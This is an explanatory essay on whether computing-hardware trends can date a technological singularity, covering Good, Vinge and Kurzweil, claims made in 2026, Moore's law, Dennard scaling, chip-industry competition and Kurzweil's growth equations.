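# Whether hardware trends determine when a technological singularity happens

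## What the singularity is and how hardware is used to date it

The technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which machine intelligence drives technological change faster than people can follow or control it. Writers disagree about what would happen in it and when it would come, but many use the same method to date it. They plot the growth of computing power over past decades, extend the line until computers match or exceed the human brain, and read off the year. The best-known result is 2045, which the American inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil has defended since his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*.

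The word "singularity" predates these forecasts. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) traces it to the mathematician John von Neumann, who once talked with his colleague Stanislaw Ulam about technical progress accelerating towards "some essential singularity in the history of the race". It seemed to Vinge that von Neumann was thinking of ordinary progress. The word was later linked to machines more intelligent than people, and it now refers to three rather different ideas.

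### Good, Vinge and Kurzweil

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could then design a better one still. Good called this repeated improvement an "intelligence explosion" and thought it more likely than not that someone would build the first ultraintelligent machine before the year 2000. He expected the builders to need a better understanding of the human brain, or of human thought, and he offered a theory of how groups of neurons hold meanings and memories. His definition is based on what the machine can do and doesn't specify an amount of computing.

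Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, adopted Good's loop and focused on what people could know about its outcome. Animals adapt only as fast as natural selection allows, but humans can solve many problems thousands of times faster by running "what if" simulations in their heads. Vinge argued that machines running those simulations faster still would leave us about as far behind as we left the animals. He called this a singularity because it is "a point where our models must be discarded". He reported that science fiction writers already felt "an opaque wall across the future" whenever they tried to extrapolate carefully.

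Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He saw four ways to get there (computers that "wake up", networks that do, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human mind), and the first three depended in large part on better hardware. He based his date range largely on the trend in hardware, which had improved along "an amazingly steady curve" for decades.

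Kurzweil describes the singularity as part of a continuous curve that becomes extremely steep as people merge with their machines. It involves no sudden break and doesn't require an intelligence explosion. In a lecture that MIT News reported in *Ray Kurzweil ’70 reinforces his optimism in tech progress* (2025), he said that by 2045, once people have fully merged with AI, human intelligence "will expand a millionfold", and that this is what he means by the singularity. He expects human-level AI, meaning AI that can do substantially all the intellectual work people can do, by 2029.

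In a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist in Good's camp, argued that the three views support one another in their modest forms but contradict one another in their ambitious forms. The modest claims are that technological advances speed up further advances, that minds smarter than ours would make the future very strange, and that smarter minds could make themselves smarter still. Kurzweil's ambitious claim is that change follows smooth curves, so one can predict fairly precisely when AI will arrive. Vinge's is that nobody can predict anything past the arrival of superhuman minds, just as nobody can say where a chess computer will move without playing at its level. Good's is that each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, so progress shifts from the speed of neurons to the speed of transistors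 and need not follow a smooth exponential. Someone who extends today's chip trend past smarter-than-human AI to describe 2099 therefore contradicts both Vinge and Good.

This objection has a narrower target than it may seem. Vinge could date his horizon from hardware without inconsistency, because he used the curve only up to the horizon. Kurzweil's 2045 is more exposed. On his schedule machines reach human level in 2029, and the same curve then runs on for another sixteen years. But human engineers produced the curve. If machines as able as those engineers take over the work in 2029, the old slope is a poor guide to what follows, and 2045 could be much too late. (It could also be too early, if each further improvement turns out harder to find than the last.)

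### Has it already begun?

The choice between these senses began to matter in practice in 2026, when several people who build or finance AI announced that the singularity had started. *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Elon Musk said so in January. In August, the founders of the payments company Stripe wrote to their investors that the world had entered it on January 1st. They cited a 50% rise in sign-ups of new businesses in a year, the largest in Stripe's history. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said "We're now, like, in the singularity" on a podcast in July, according to *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (ABC News, 2026). On October 17, Jack Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic, told economists and bankers at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok that "the singularity is here", in a speech he published in *Import AI 477* (Clark,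 2026).

Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, was a little more careful when he closed Google's developer conference in May by placing humanity "at the foothills of the singularity". He later told Albergotti (2026), in *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about ‘singularity’*, that he takes the term to mean "the era that we're in". He also thought that artificial general intelligence, roughly what this account calls human-level AI, could arrive within four years, according to Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026).

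Clark explained that he meant AI speeding up scientific and technical progress so much that humans find it hard to keep up. As evidence, he pointed to AI's part in solving long-standing mathematical problems and to Anthropic's own researchers, who now produce almost ten times as much code as in the company's first four years. His claim is about the speed of progress, so it can be true even if people still run the laboratories.

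Good's loop requires more than this, and by that standard the explosion had not happened by August 2026. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reported that month that no company had reached full "recursive self-improvement", in which AI keeps building more powerful successors with minimal human guidance. People still chose the research goals, checked the results and oversaw the computing infrastructure. Anthropic, Clark's company, wrote "We are not there yet" in *When AI builds itself*, referring to AI that could design and develop its successor autonomously.

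Kurzweil, meanwhile, still predicts 2045. "I'm sticking with that prediction," he told the American radio programme Science Friday while discussing his 2024 book. According to a September 2026 Hungarian news report, itmania.hu's *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint*, he still held to his old forecasts. So in the autumn of 2026, people could agree about the state of hardware and still disagree about whether the singularity was under way, had yet to start, or was nineteen years off.

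Even the same speaker can use the term inconsistently. On a podcast released on December 6, Altman said humanity was "on the eve of the singularity", five months after saying it was already inside. Sanders (2026), in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*, reported the remark and noted that the term has no agreed measurable threshold. Altman's reasoning had also moved closer to Vinge's. He said that once models are much smarter than people, it is hard to have a strong intuition about what they can do or how quickly. Most of these speakers also run or helped to found companies that gain from the claim, which is a reason to ask how they define the term before treating their statements as evidence.

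### Measuring computing

Computing appeals to forecasters in large part because it is far easier to measure than intelligence. The basic unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a computer. Speed is the number of operations per second, written FLOP/s. Price-performance is the speed that one inflation-adjusted dollar buys. Training compute is the total number of operations used to train one AI model. Total installed computing is the combined speed of all existing computers.

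Suppose a chip does 10¹⁵ FLOP/s (a thousand trillion) and costs $10,000. Its price-performance is 10¹¹ FLOP/s per dollar. If a company trains a model by running a thousand of these chips at full speed for 10⁷ seconds, or nearly four months, the training compute is 10¹⁵ × 1,000 × 10⁷ = 10²⁵ FLOP. If the world's only computers are ten thousand of these chips, total installed computing is 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. If the company then buys ten times as many chips for its next model and runs them for the same length of time, training compute rises tenfold but price-performance does not change. A forecaster who gives a growth rate for "computing" therefore has to say which quantity is meant, since higher spending alone can make training compute grow faster than price-performance.

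The doubling time is how long a quantity takes to double, and an order of magnitude is a factor of ten. Ten doublings multiply a quantity by 1,024, or about three orders of magnitude. In the familiar form of Moore's law, the number of components on a chip doubles every two years, so ten doublings take twenty years.

Forecasters usually draw such growth on a logarithmic chart, where each equal step up the vertical axis multiplies the quantity by ten, so steady doubling appears as a straight line. Kurzweil told Science Friday that his chart of price-performance, which runs from electrical relays through single transistors to integrated circuits, shows "an absolutely straight line". In remarks collected in *Ray Kurzweil*, a page of updates on his forecasts, he put the gain since 1939 at 75 quadrillion-fold and said he had used this data in 1999 to predict human-level machines by 2029. A gain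 of that size is about 56 doublings, or one every year and a half.

Exponential growth is a straight line on a logarithmic chart, with no bend to mark a starting point. On an ordinary chart the same growth seems to turn sharply upwards, but where it seems to turn depends on the height of the vertical axis. Extending the chart by ten years, with the axis rescaled to fit, moves the apparent bend ten years later. To get a date from the curve, a forecaster therefore has to choose a threshold on other grounds.

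It also matters what kind of growth the curve shows. In exponential growth the doubling time stays the same. In double exponential growth the rate of growth itself grows exponentially: doublings come quicker and quicker, and the line on a logarithmic chart bends upwards, yet the quantity remains finite at every date. Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns, his claim that evolutionary processes, technology included, improve exponentially at a rate that itself rises, is a claim of this kind. (The straight line he described on the radio would be plain exponential growth.)

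In hyperbolic growth, each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time the previous one took. If the first doubling takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into four years, and the quantity reaches infinity on a definite date. Of the three kinds of growth, only this one contains a singularity in the mathematical sense. Good's loop would follow this pattern if every generation of machines designed the next in a fixed fraction of the time its own design had taken. No physical quantity becomes infinite, so a hyperbolic curve gives the date by which it must stop describing the quantity. That is fairly close to Vinge's idea of a point where the models stop working.

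### From the curve to a date

The argument that connects hardware with the singularity has four steps.

1. Computing power grows along a regular curve.
2. The curve will continue.
3. A known amount of computing suffices for human-level or greater intelligence.
4. So the date at which the curve crosses that amount is the date of the singularity.

Vinge's essay shows how much the date depends on the third step. In August 1992 the supercomputer maker Thinking Machines Corporation held a workshop on how to build a machine that thinks, and the participants disagreed about how much computing a brain does. Some thought the largest computers of the day were within three orders of magnitude of it. Most accepted an estimate by the robotics researcher Hans Moravec that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years. Others suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people generally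 believe, so the gap might be as large as ten orders of magnitude. If computing power doubles every two years, a gap of three orders of magnitude closes in about 2012 and a gap of ten closes in about 2058, so the same hardware trend gives dates 46 years apart.

The second step was just as uncertain. Vinge thought that if the gap really was that wide, engineers might fail to automate the increasingly complex work of designing chips. Hardware progress would then level off in the early 2000s, before anyone closed the gap, and there might never be a singularity. Twelve years later, in *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, Vinge (2005) described the singularity as one of several possible scenarios. In it, exponential growth lasts "at least long enough to create our post-human successors". In another, hardware and software settle into an equilibrium, and programmers dig through old code or reinvent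 it.

The fourth step also infers that a mind will exist once there is enough computing power for one, but someone still has to write or train the software. Vinge expected that to be tricky, with many false starts. He concluded that self-aware machines would probably arrive only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain, which puts the date later than the crossing point by an amount that can't be read from a hardware chart.

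Whether hardware trends "determine" the date of the singularity depends on what "determine" means. In the strongest sense, they fix the date. Software follows promptly once computers are powerful enough, so anyone with the right hardware curve and the right threshold can name the year. Kurzweil's forecasts need something close to this claim. In a weaker sense, hardware sets a lower bound, which rules out early years but doesn't show how long the wait will be afterwards. Vinge held a version of this view when he called it "probably foolish" to expect human-equivalent machines before hardware as powerful as a brain, although he allowed for the far-fetched case of a mind that runs on less powerful hardware and thinks slowly. In the weakest sense, hardware is one influence among others. Cheaper computing brings the singularity nearer, but so might a better algorithm or a larger research budget,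 so a forecaster who knew exactly how chips would improve still wouldn't know the year.

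## Miniaturisation and competition between chipmakers

The hardware trend that forecasters extrapolate mostly reflects the progress of one industry. For about half a century, chipmakers shrank transistors, the electrical switches in processors and memory, on a fairly regular schedule. Smaller transistors were also faster and used less energy, which made shrinking them worthwhile, and competition kept manufacturers on schedule. Both incentives are weaker than when the trend began, because shrinking transistors lost some of its physical benefits in the 2000s and far fewer companies now compete.

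### Moore's two forecasts

Gordon Moore published his first forecast in April 1965, when he directed research at Fairchild Semiconductor, a Californian chipmaker. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, he drew his line through only five data points, from the years 1959 to 1964.

*Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965) graphed the number of components per chip that gave the lowest cost per component in each year. Components on one chip share the silicon and the package, so adding more at first makes each one cheaper. But a more complex chip is more likely to contain a flaw that ruins it, so beyond some number the cost per component rises again. In 1965 the cost per component was lowest at 50 components. That number had roughly doubled every year, and Moore expected it to reach about 1,000 by 1970 and, after roughly ten doublings in all, 65,000 by 1975.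 He saw no physical obstacle. At the spacing engineers already used, 65,000 components would fit into a quarter of a square inch.

The industry managed nine doublings in the decade instead of ten, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Better, Cheaper Chips*. Moore had co-founded Intel by then, and in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (1975) he broke the growth down by cause to see whether it could last. He estimated that complexity had risen about 65,000-fold since 1959. Larger chips accounted for a factor of 20 and finer lines for a factor of 32, or 640 together. He attributed the remaining factor of about 100 to "circuit and device cleverness", meaning that designers had learnt to waste less of the surface on wiring and insulation.

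Moore thought cleverer design could yield at most another factor of four, because a new type of memory, the charge-coupled device, already packed its parts about as tightly as possible. He therefore expected growth to slow to a doubling every two years by the end of the decade. His own figures support this forecast, since larger chips and finer lines alone account for just over nine doublings in sixteen years, or one every 21 months.

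He got the new rate about right, but not when the slowdown would start. Natural background radiation caused errors in the charge-coupled memories, the product failed, and growth slowed almost at once. Among memory chips that went on sale between the late 1970s and the mid-1990s, density doubled about every 26 months.

Moore's chart was also smoother than the history behind it. It has no chips from 1965 to 1968, because Moore plotted only chips near the limit of what the industry could make, and he found none in those years. In 1977 Robert Noyce, Intel's other founder, reprinted the chart in two widely read magazine articles without explaining how Moore had chosen the chips, so it looked like a record of chips in general.

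### Dennard scaling

To double the components on a chip of fixed size, a manufacturer has to halve the area of each one. A square with half the area has sides √½ ≈ 0.71 times as long, so every length shrinks by about 30%. Chipmakers call each step a process generation, or node. The numbers in successive node names (10, 7 and 5 nanometres, for instance) still fall by about this factor, although they no longer match the size of any part of the transistor.

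Twice as many transistors in the same area could produce twice the heat. In *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions* (1974), Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues at IBM worked out how to avoid this. They divided the voltages and every length in the transistor, including the thickness of its insulating layer, by a factor κ. They also multiplied the concentration of the impurities that control how silicon conducts by κ. The National Academies put the typical value of κ at 1.4 per generation.

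| Property | Change | With κ = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Length, width, insulator thickness | ÷ κ | 0.71 |
| Voltage | ÷ κ | 0.71 |
| Current | ÷ κ | 0.71 |
| Capacitance (charge stored per volt) | ÷ κ | 0.71 |
| Switching delay | ÷ κ | 0.71 |
| Power per circuit | ÷ κ² | 0.5 |
| Area per circuit | ÷ κ² | 0.5 |
| Power per unit area | none | 1 |

The lower rows follow from the upper ones. The electric field is voltage divided by distance, and both shrink equally, so the field stays the same and electrons move as fast as before. Capacitance depends on area divided by the thickness of the insulator, so it falls by a factor of κ²/κ = κ. The delay of a circuit is voltage times capacitance divided by current, so it also falls by κ. Power is voltage times current, so it falls by κ², as the area does. The chip therefore holds twice as many circuits, each 1.4 times as fast, but gives off no more heat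 per square millimetre.

Dennard and colleagues tested the rules with κ = 5, shrinking a transistor so that its channel went from 5 micrometres to 1. When they also divided the voltage and current scales by five, the measured curves of the two devices looked much the same.

Each generation therefore gave about 2 × 1.4 = 2.8 times as many switching operations per second from the same area and power. If a generation takes two years, that is a doubling every 16 months. The popular version of Moore's law, with a doubling every 18 months, comes from roughly this reasoning. David House, an Intel executive, derived it for performance, whereas Moore had counted components.

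The blog post *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (The Shape of Code, 2026) argues that without Dennard scaling, the extra transistors would eventually have melted the chip. That seems right for chips on which every transistor runs at full speed, but it is too strong as a claim about component counts. After the scaling failed, designers found other ways to limit the heat, so the counts kept rising.

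### Why clock speeds stalled

A transistor turns on when the voltage at its gate passes a threshold, but it still leaks a little current below that threshold. The leakage falls exponentially as the gate voltage drops. Dennard and colleagues had already noticed that the steepness of this fall depends on temperature, not size, so it did not change as transistors shrank. Cooling the chip would have helped, but it would have upset the other scaling rules, so the IBM team concluded that designers had to accept the leakage.

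For years this did little harm, because the team's ordinary transistor had a threshold of about 2 volts and even the shrunken one had 0.4 volts. In 2005, *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS*, by Horowitz, Alon and colleagues, described how the room for further reductions ran out. It estimated that leakage rises tenfold for every 80 millivolts the threshold falls. By the 90-nanometre generation, the best threshold for a fast circuit was about 180 millivolts. Multiplying that by 0.71 once more would have raised leakage four- or fivefold.

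If the threshold voltage can't fall, the supply voltage can't fall much either, because the transistor slows down as the two approach each other. Horowitz and colleagues found that supply voltage fell slowly or not at all from the 130-nanometre generation onwards. The table's figures then no longer hold, because the energy of one switching operation is proportional to capacitance times voltage squared. Under Dennard's rules that energy fell by a factor of κ³ in each generation, but at a fixed voltage it falls only by a factor of κ. The same area then holds twice as many circuits, each running 1.4 times as fast, and gives off twice the heat. Even at a constant clock speed, the heat per unit area rises by a factor of 1.4 in each generation if all the circuits are busy.

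Designers had also exhausted the gains from splitting a processor's work into shorter steps. A processor's clock sets how many steps it takes per second, and shorter steps had let engineers raise clock speeds by a factor of about two per generation, while the transistors themselves sped up by only about 1.4. Partly for this reason, Horowitz and colleagues calculated, the power per unit area of microprocessors rose 30-fold from the mid-1980s. Clock speeds climbed from about 5 megahertz in the IBM PC of 1981 to about 2 gigahertz in 2000, then levelled off near 3.5 gigahertz.

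Dennard scaling, in which supply voltage falls in step with transistor size, was never quite steady. Manufacturers kept the supply at 5 volts through four generations, from the early 1980s to the mid-1990s. They could do so because they had switched to CMOS, a type of circuit that used about a tenth of the power of its predecessor. Voltage then fell in step with size for only a few generations before levelling off.

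### Many processors in place of one fast one

The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) said that the "dramatic exponential growth in single-processor performance" had ended and called for a new era of parallel computing. A circuit uses less energy per operation when it runs more slowly, so two units at half speed can do the work of one at full speed with less power. Chipmakers therefore began to put two processors, or cores, on a chip, and later many more.

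Programs used to run faster on each new chip without being changed, but they run faster on a multicore chip only if programmers can divide up the work. In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl worked out how much this can limit the speed-up. If a fraction *p* of a job has to run in sequence, *n* processors speed it up by a factor of 1/(*p* + (1 − *p*)/*n*). With *p* = 0.1, a hundred processors give a speed-up of about 9, and no number of processors gives more than 10.

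John Gustafson later pointed out that people with more processors usually take on bigger jobs. If the divisible part of the job grows with the number of processors, the gain is *p* + (1 − *p*)*n*, which is about 90 in the same example. Graphics fits this second case well because a computer can calculate thousands of points of an image at once. Graphics processing units (GPUs) therefore have many small arithmetic units working in parallel. Training a neural network is mostly multiplying large tables of numbers, which divides up just as easily, so AI developers could use the same chips.

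Specialised circuits can save more energy because they leave out most of the overhead that consumes much of a general-purpose processor's energy. Horowitz and colleagues expected the largest savings from reworking the problem so that it needs less computation, which can cut power by orders of magnitude. They warned that each of these gains requires knowledge of the application.

A chart of FLOP/s per dollar does not show this change, because it adds up the operations of all the units on a chip. Its line can stay straight through the 2000s even though the speed of a single chain of calculations nearly stopped increasing. Predicting the date of machine intelligence from that line assumes that the work intelligence requires can be split among many units working in parallel. This has turned out to be largely true for neural networks, but the hardware trend did not guarantee it.

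### How rivalry set the pace

Physics explains why shrinking components was worthwhile, but not why it happened about every two years. Until the late 1970s, chipmakers sold many incompatible products. If the few companies developing a chip ran late, the whole generation of chips was late, and nobody lost much.

One company's memory chips could replace another's, so buyers looked mainly at price, and costs fell quickly as output grew. A company that entered late had high costs just when prices were collapsing. Between 1976 and 1979, the Japanese government and five electronics companies ran a joint research programme to catch up with the United States, and the government paid about 40% of the cost. For the next generation of chips, which held 64 kilobits, most American firms tried new techniques that they would need later, and this delayed them. The Japanese firms improved their existing designs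 and reached the market almost two years earlier. By 1983 they had three-quarters of the world market.

The episode made it risky for chipmakers to delay, but also to be too ambitious, since the American firms had fallen behind by attempting too much at once. The safest plan was to move at the pace everyone else expected. When companies fear falling behind an expected pace, the expectation becomes self-fulfilling because they plan and invest to meet it.

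Intel also promoted the prophecy on purpose. The historian Lécuyer (2020) argues in *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* that Moore designed his law as a tool for driving innovation, selling chips and beating competitors. Intel couldn't shrink transistors alone, because other companies made the materials and the manufacturing equipment. Those suppliers had to time their work to the chipmakers' plans, since a machine that was ready two years early would have no customers and one that was two years late would delay everybody. Moore and his closest associates therefore publicised the law and set up national and later international roadmaps setting out what the industry would need and when. Lécuyer credits this with helping Intel to dominate the industry until the mid-2010s.

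Moore, however, said in 2005 that he doubted anybody had at first planned a business around his 1975 forecast. Both accounts can be true if companies began planning around it only in the following decade, once Japanese competition made it important to keep to the schedule. Either way, the steady trend of the 1980s and 1990s was partly a result of companies planning to meet it.

### Rock's law and the leading edge

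Moore described a second trend, which he attributed to Arthur Rock, a member of Intel's board. Under Rock's law, as the economics blog Conversable Economist summarises it, the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. Components per chip quadruple in that time, so the factory cost per component still halves, but the owner needs twice the revenue to pay for the factory. The market has room for fewer and fewer such factories unless it also doubles every four years, growing 19% a year.

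*From Moore's Law to Market Rivalry*, a November 2025 paper by Brian Albrecht, Geoffrey Manne, David Teece and Mario Zúñiga for the International Center for Law & Economics, describes how the cost of chip factories has risen. A leading factory cost a few million dollars in the late 1960s, a few billion in the early 2000s and $10–20 billion or more by 2025. Until the early 2000s, the cost doubled about every three and a half years, which fits well with Rock's law that it doubles about every four. Growth since then has been too slow to fit the law, with a doubling only every seven years even on the steepest reading of the figures. Costs are still very high, though, and one of the newest machines for printing patterns on silicon costs over $400 million.

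ICLE describes the industry as a series of races, one for each process generation. A company commits tens of billions of dollars three or four years before it knows whether the process will work or who will buy the chips. TSMC, a Taiwanese company that manufactures chips that other companies design, has spent roughly 30–50% of its revenue on plant and equipment every year since 2009. The winner takes most of the best orders. In about 2020, TSMC reached the 5-nanometre generation six to nine months before Samsung and won nearly all the major orders for mobile phone chips.

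In 2014 TSMC committed to printing chips with extreme ultraviolet light, which draws finer lines, although the technique still had serious unsolved problems. Intel tried to extend the older method to its 10-nanometre process, ran into long delays, and by 2020 had lost a lead it had held for decades. The overall trend continued because TSMC and Samsung kept miniaturising.

Other chipmakers have stopped competing at the leading edge. GlobalFoundries, for example, stopped developing its 7-nanometre process in 2018 because it judged the risk too high for the likely return. At the end of 2025, the leading-edge competitors were essentially TSMC, Samsung and Intel. Intel had just begun mass production of its 18A process, which is in the 2-nanometre class, at a factory in Arizona. But it had found little outside demand for 18A, and had warned that it might cancel the next process, 14A, if it could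 not win a major customer. Samsung had been about to delay its new factory in Texas for lack of customers, but a large order from Tesla kept the project going. The American government had bought a stake in Intel, so there were now political as well as commercial reasons for the company to stay in the competition.

ICLE uses this history to argue against antitrust action, saying that every race gives the losers a new chance. The evidence partly supports this. Intel's fall shows that leaders are vulnerable, but the recent changes of position were all among companies already competing, and the number of companies able to enter the race has kept falling.

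### Chips, whole systems and users

Sustained exponential growth in computing needs improvement at three levels together: the chip, the whole system and the community of users. If one level stops improving, it holds back the other two. For example, a faster chip does little good if the computer's memory can't supply it with data fast enough or if nobody buys the computer.

The fastest computers have gained speed more quickly than chips have gained components. Between 1965 and 2015 the speed of the world's fastest computers rose about a trillionfold, or 40 doublings. If the number of components on a chip doubled nine times up to 1975 and every two years after that, it doubled only 29 times over the same period. The other eleven doublings in speed, a factor of about 2,000, came chiefly from faster clocks and more chips in each machine. Clock speeds have since stalled, and adding chips costs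 money and uses more electricity.

Chipmakers get their money from users. In the simplest model of adoption, each user persuades others at a rate *a*, and the number of users *n* out of a possible *N* grows as d*n*/d*t* = *an*(1 − *n*/*N*). Growth is nearly exponential while *n* is small, then slows as *n* approaches *N*, producing an S-shaped curve. The chip industry has avoided this slowdown by finding new markets, moving from personal computers to smartphones and then to AI. ICLE gives TSMC's work for Apple as an example. After Apple approached it in 2010, TSMC borrowed $7 billion, invested $9 billion and had a new factory running within eleven months.

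Engineers have repeatedly replaced technologies that were reaching their limits, and may do so for decades more, so the three levels can be read as grounds for optimism. But the argument establishes only what growth needs, not that the next technology will exist when the old one levels off or that the next market will be large enough to pay for it.

### Does the trend deserve to be called a law?

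Expectation and rivalry can make a forecast of hardware progress self-fulfilling only if physics permits the pace, as clock speeds show. Chipmakers had strong reasons to keep raising them: customers expected it, competitors were trying to do it, and the roadmaps and research budgets were in place. Speeds grew about 400-fold from 1981 to 2000. Extending that trend would have predicted processors running at roughly 5,000 gigahertz by 2025, but physical limits kept actual speeds far lower.

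As long as chips can still be made smaller, competition makes the trend less dependent on any one company. American delays in 1980 didn't hold up the memory chip, and Intel's troubles with its 10-nanometre process didn't stop smaller generations from following. In either case, a forecaster who looked only at the leading company would have been too pessimistic. But competition protects the trend only if rivals are ready to take over, which is less likely with three companies than with a dozen.

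Miniaturisation can also stall for commercial reasons while further shrinking is still physically possible. GlobalFoundries abandoned a generation that two competitors went on to make, and Intel's doubts about 14A were about whether it would find customers. American chip companies have spent about 30% of their revenue on research and equipment since 2001, in good years and bad. If that share holds, a lasting fall in sales would cut funding for the next generation by a similar proportion, even though each generation takes more research effort than the last.

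Moore's law has a good record partly because people have revised it. It began as a yearly doubling of the number of components per chip at which each component was cheapest, became a two-year doubling, and for a time described mainly memory chips. Others turned it into a rule about performance. According to ICLE, customers now take it to mean predictable, on-time gains in performance per watt and per dollar. Each version described its period reasonably well, but people revised the law whenever the facts changed, so it can't be said to have survived sixty years of testing.

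It is safer to treat the trend as a conditional forecast that chips will keep improving at about this rate if physics allows it and somebody keeps paying. This weakens any date based on the trend, because continued funding now depends partly on AI itself. TSMC expanded its capacity for Nvidia, the leading designer of GPUs, because it expected demand for AI chips to surge. If AI keeps producing revenue, it will help pay for the hardware that the forecasts assume. If it disappoints investors for several years, hardware progress could slow for that reason alone, and the forecast date would no longer hold.

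## Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) expected Moore's law to end by 2019, because transistors would by then be only a few atoms wide, but he did not expect computing to stop improving. Randy Isaac, who headed basic science at IBM, had described Moore's law as a set of industry expectations and goals. Kurzweil thought that something more general lay behind it, which he called the law of accelerating returns.

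Kurzweil argues that technological progress speeds up because people use the best methods of one stage to create the next, as when engineers design a new chip on computers that contain the old one. The "returns" of this progress, such as speed or value for money, therefore grow exponentially. As computing becomes cheaper and more useful, people also spend more on it, which he argues adds a second level of growth and makes the whole double exponential. Any single method, which he calls a paradigm, follows an S-curve and eventually levels off, but a new paradigm then takes over and exponential growth continues.

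Kurzweil applies the law to DNA sequencing, computer memory, communications and the shrinking size of machines, and also to technical progress as a whole, whose rate he thought was doubling every decade. From this he concluded that the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. Counting each decade at the rate it reaches by its end gives 10 × (2 + 4 + … + 1,024), or about 20,000, while a smoothly rising rate gives just under 15,000. Neither number means much because Kurzweil doesn't give a unit for measuring a "year of progress". Most of the evidence for the law comes from computing because progress there can be measured in units.

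### Forty-nine machines and five paradigms

Kurzweil plotted how many instructions per second $1,000 bought, adjusted for inflation, for 49 well-known calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. *The future of accelerating intelligence* (Kurzweil, 2002) lists the five paradigms on the chart as electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Electromechanical calculators date back to the machines that counted the 1890 American census. A vacuum-tube computer predicted Eisenhower's election for CBS, and the first space launches used transistor-based machines. Moore's law describes only the fifth paradigm, integrated circuits.

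In *THE SINGULARITY*, a talk from the year before, Kurzweil (2001) explained how one paradigm gives way to another. Engineers shrank vacuum tubes until they could not make them any smaller and still keep the vacuum. The transistor was a different device, so it did not have this limit. He expected the sixth paradigm to be three-dimensional circuits, since chips, unlike the brain, are flat.

Kurzweil found that the speed per dollar of 49 computing machines curved upwards on a logarithmic chart. It had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950 and every two years between 1950 and 1966, and by 2001 it was doubling every year.

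Hans Moravec, the robotics researcher whose brain estimate Vinge had used, had already traced the trend back to before the computer chip. Moravec (1998), in *Faster than exponential growth in computing power*, charted 150 machines built between 1900 and 1997. The computing speed that $1,000 could buy rose a thousandfold from 1900 to 1940 and a millionfold from 1940 to 1980, doubling about every four years and then every two. The computer scientist Jim Gray drew partly on Moravec's data and found a slower start. Gray (1999), in *What Next?*, gave doubling times of seven years before transistors, 2.3 years from 1955 to 1985, and one year after that. Kurzweil, Moravec and Gray all saw acceleration, though the early figures depend heavily on which machines one counts and how.

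The acceleration is gentle, but its effect over decades is large. If the doubling time fell from three years in about 1930 (the middle of Kurzweil's first period) to one year in 2001, the growth rate tripled in 71 years, rising by about 1.5% a year. If that continued, the doubling time would fall to six months by 2045. Computing would then double about 63 times between 2001 and 2045, compared with 44 times at a constant doubling time of one year. The 19 extra doublings would multiply computing by a further factor of half a million.

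### The equations

Kurzweil put the law into mathematical form in an appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005). He writes *V* for the power of computing, in calculations per second per unit of cost, and *W* for the world's knowledge of how to design and build computers. He begins with two assumptions:

*V* = *c*₁*W*

d*W*/d*t* = *c*₂*V*

If computing power *V* is proportional to knowledge *W* (*V* = *c*₁*W*), and knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power (d*W*/d*t* = *c*₂*V*), then d*W*/d*t* = *c*₁*c*₂*W*. Knowledge therefore grows exponentially, as *W* = *W*₀ exp(*c*₁*c*₂*t*), and computing power grows at the same rate. Because the doubling time, ln 2/(*c*₁*c*₂), is constant, this feedback between computers and knowledge produces an ordinary Moore's law, without the shortening doubling times that acceleration would require.

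To get acceleration, Kurzweil adds the resources that people devote to computing, *N*, and assumes that they grow exponentially too:

*N* = *c*₃ exp(*c*₄*t*)

Knowledge now grows in proportion to *N* times *V*, so

d*W*/d*t* = *c*₁*c*₂*c*₃ exp(*c*₄*t*) *W*

Dividing both sides by *W* gives the growth rate of knowledge, *c*₁*c*₂*c*₃ exp(*c*₄*t*), which itself grows exponentially at the rate *c*₄. Integrating gives

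*W* = *W*₀ exp[(*c*₁*c*₂*c*₃/*c*₄)(exp(*c*₄*t*) − 1)]

This is double exponential growth, an exponential inside an exponential. (The appendix leaves out the −1, which only changes the meaning of *W*₀.) Kurzweil's 2001 essay made a mistake that the appendix corrects. From the same assumptions, he derived a formula of the form *a*(*b*^(*ct*))^(*dt*). He called that a double exponential too, but the two exponents multiply to give *b*^(*cdt*²), so the growth rate rises only linearly.

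### Finite at every date

In the double exponential, exp(*c*₄*t*) is finite at every date, so *W* is finite too. Growth of the form d*W*/d*t* = *W*ᵃ is hyperbolic when *a* is above 1. With *a* = 2 and a starting value of 1, the solution is *W* = 1/(1 − *t*), which reaches 2 at *t* = 0.5, 10 at *t* = 0.9 and infinity at *t* = 1. *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 2003) shows that lowering *a* towards 1 delays the infinity, to *t* = 10 when *a* is 1.1 and *t* = 100 when *a* is 1.01, but removes it only when *a* is exactly 1.

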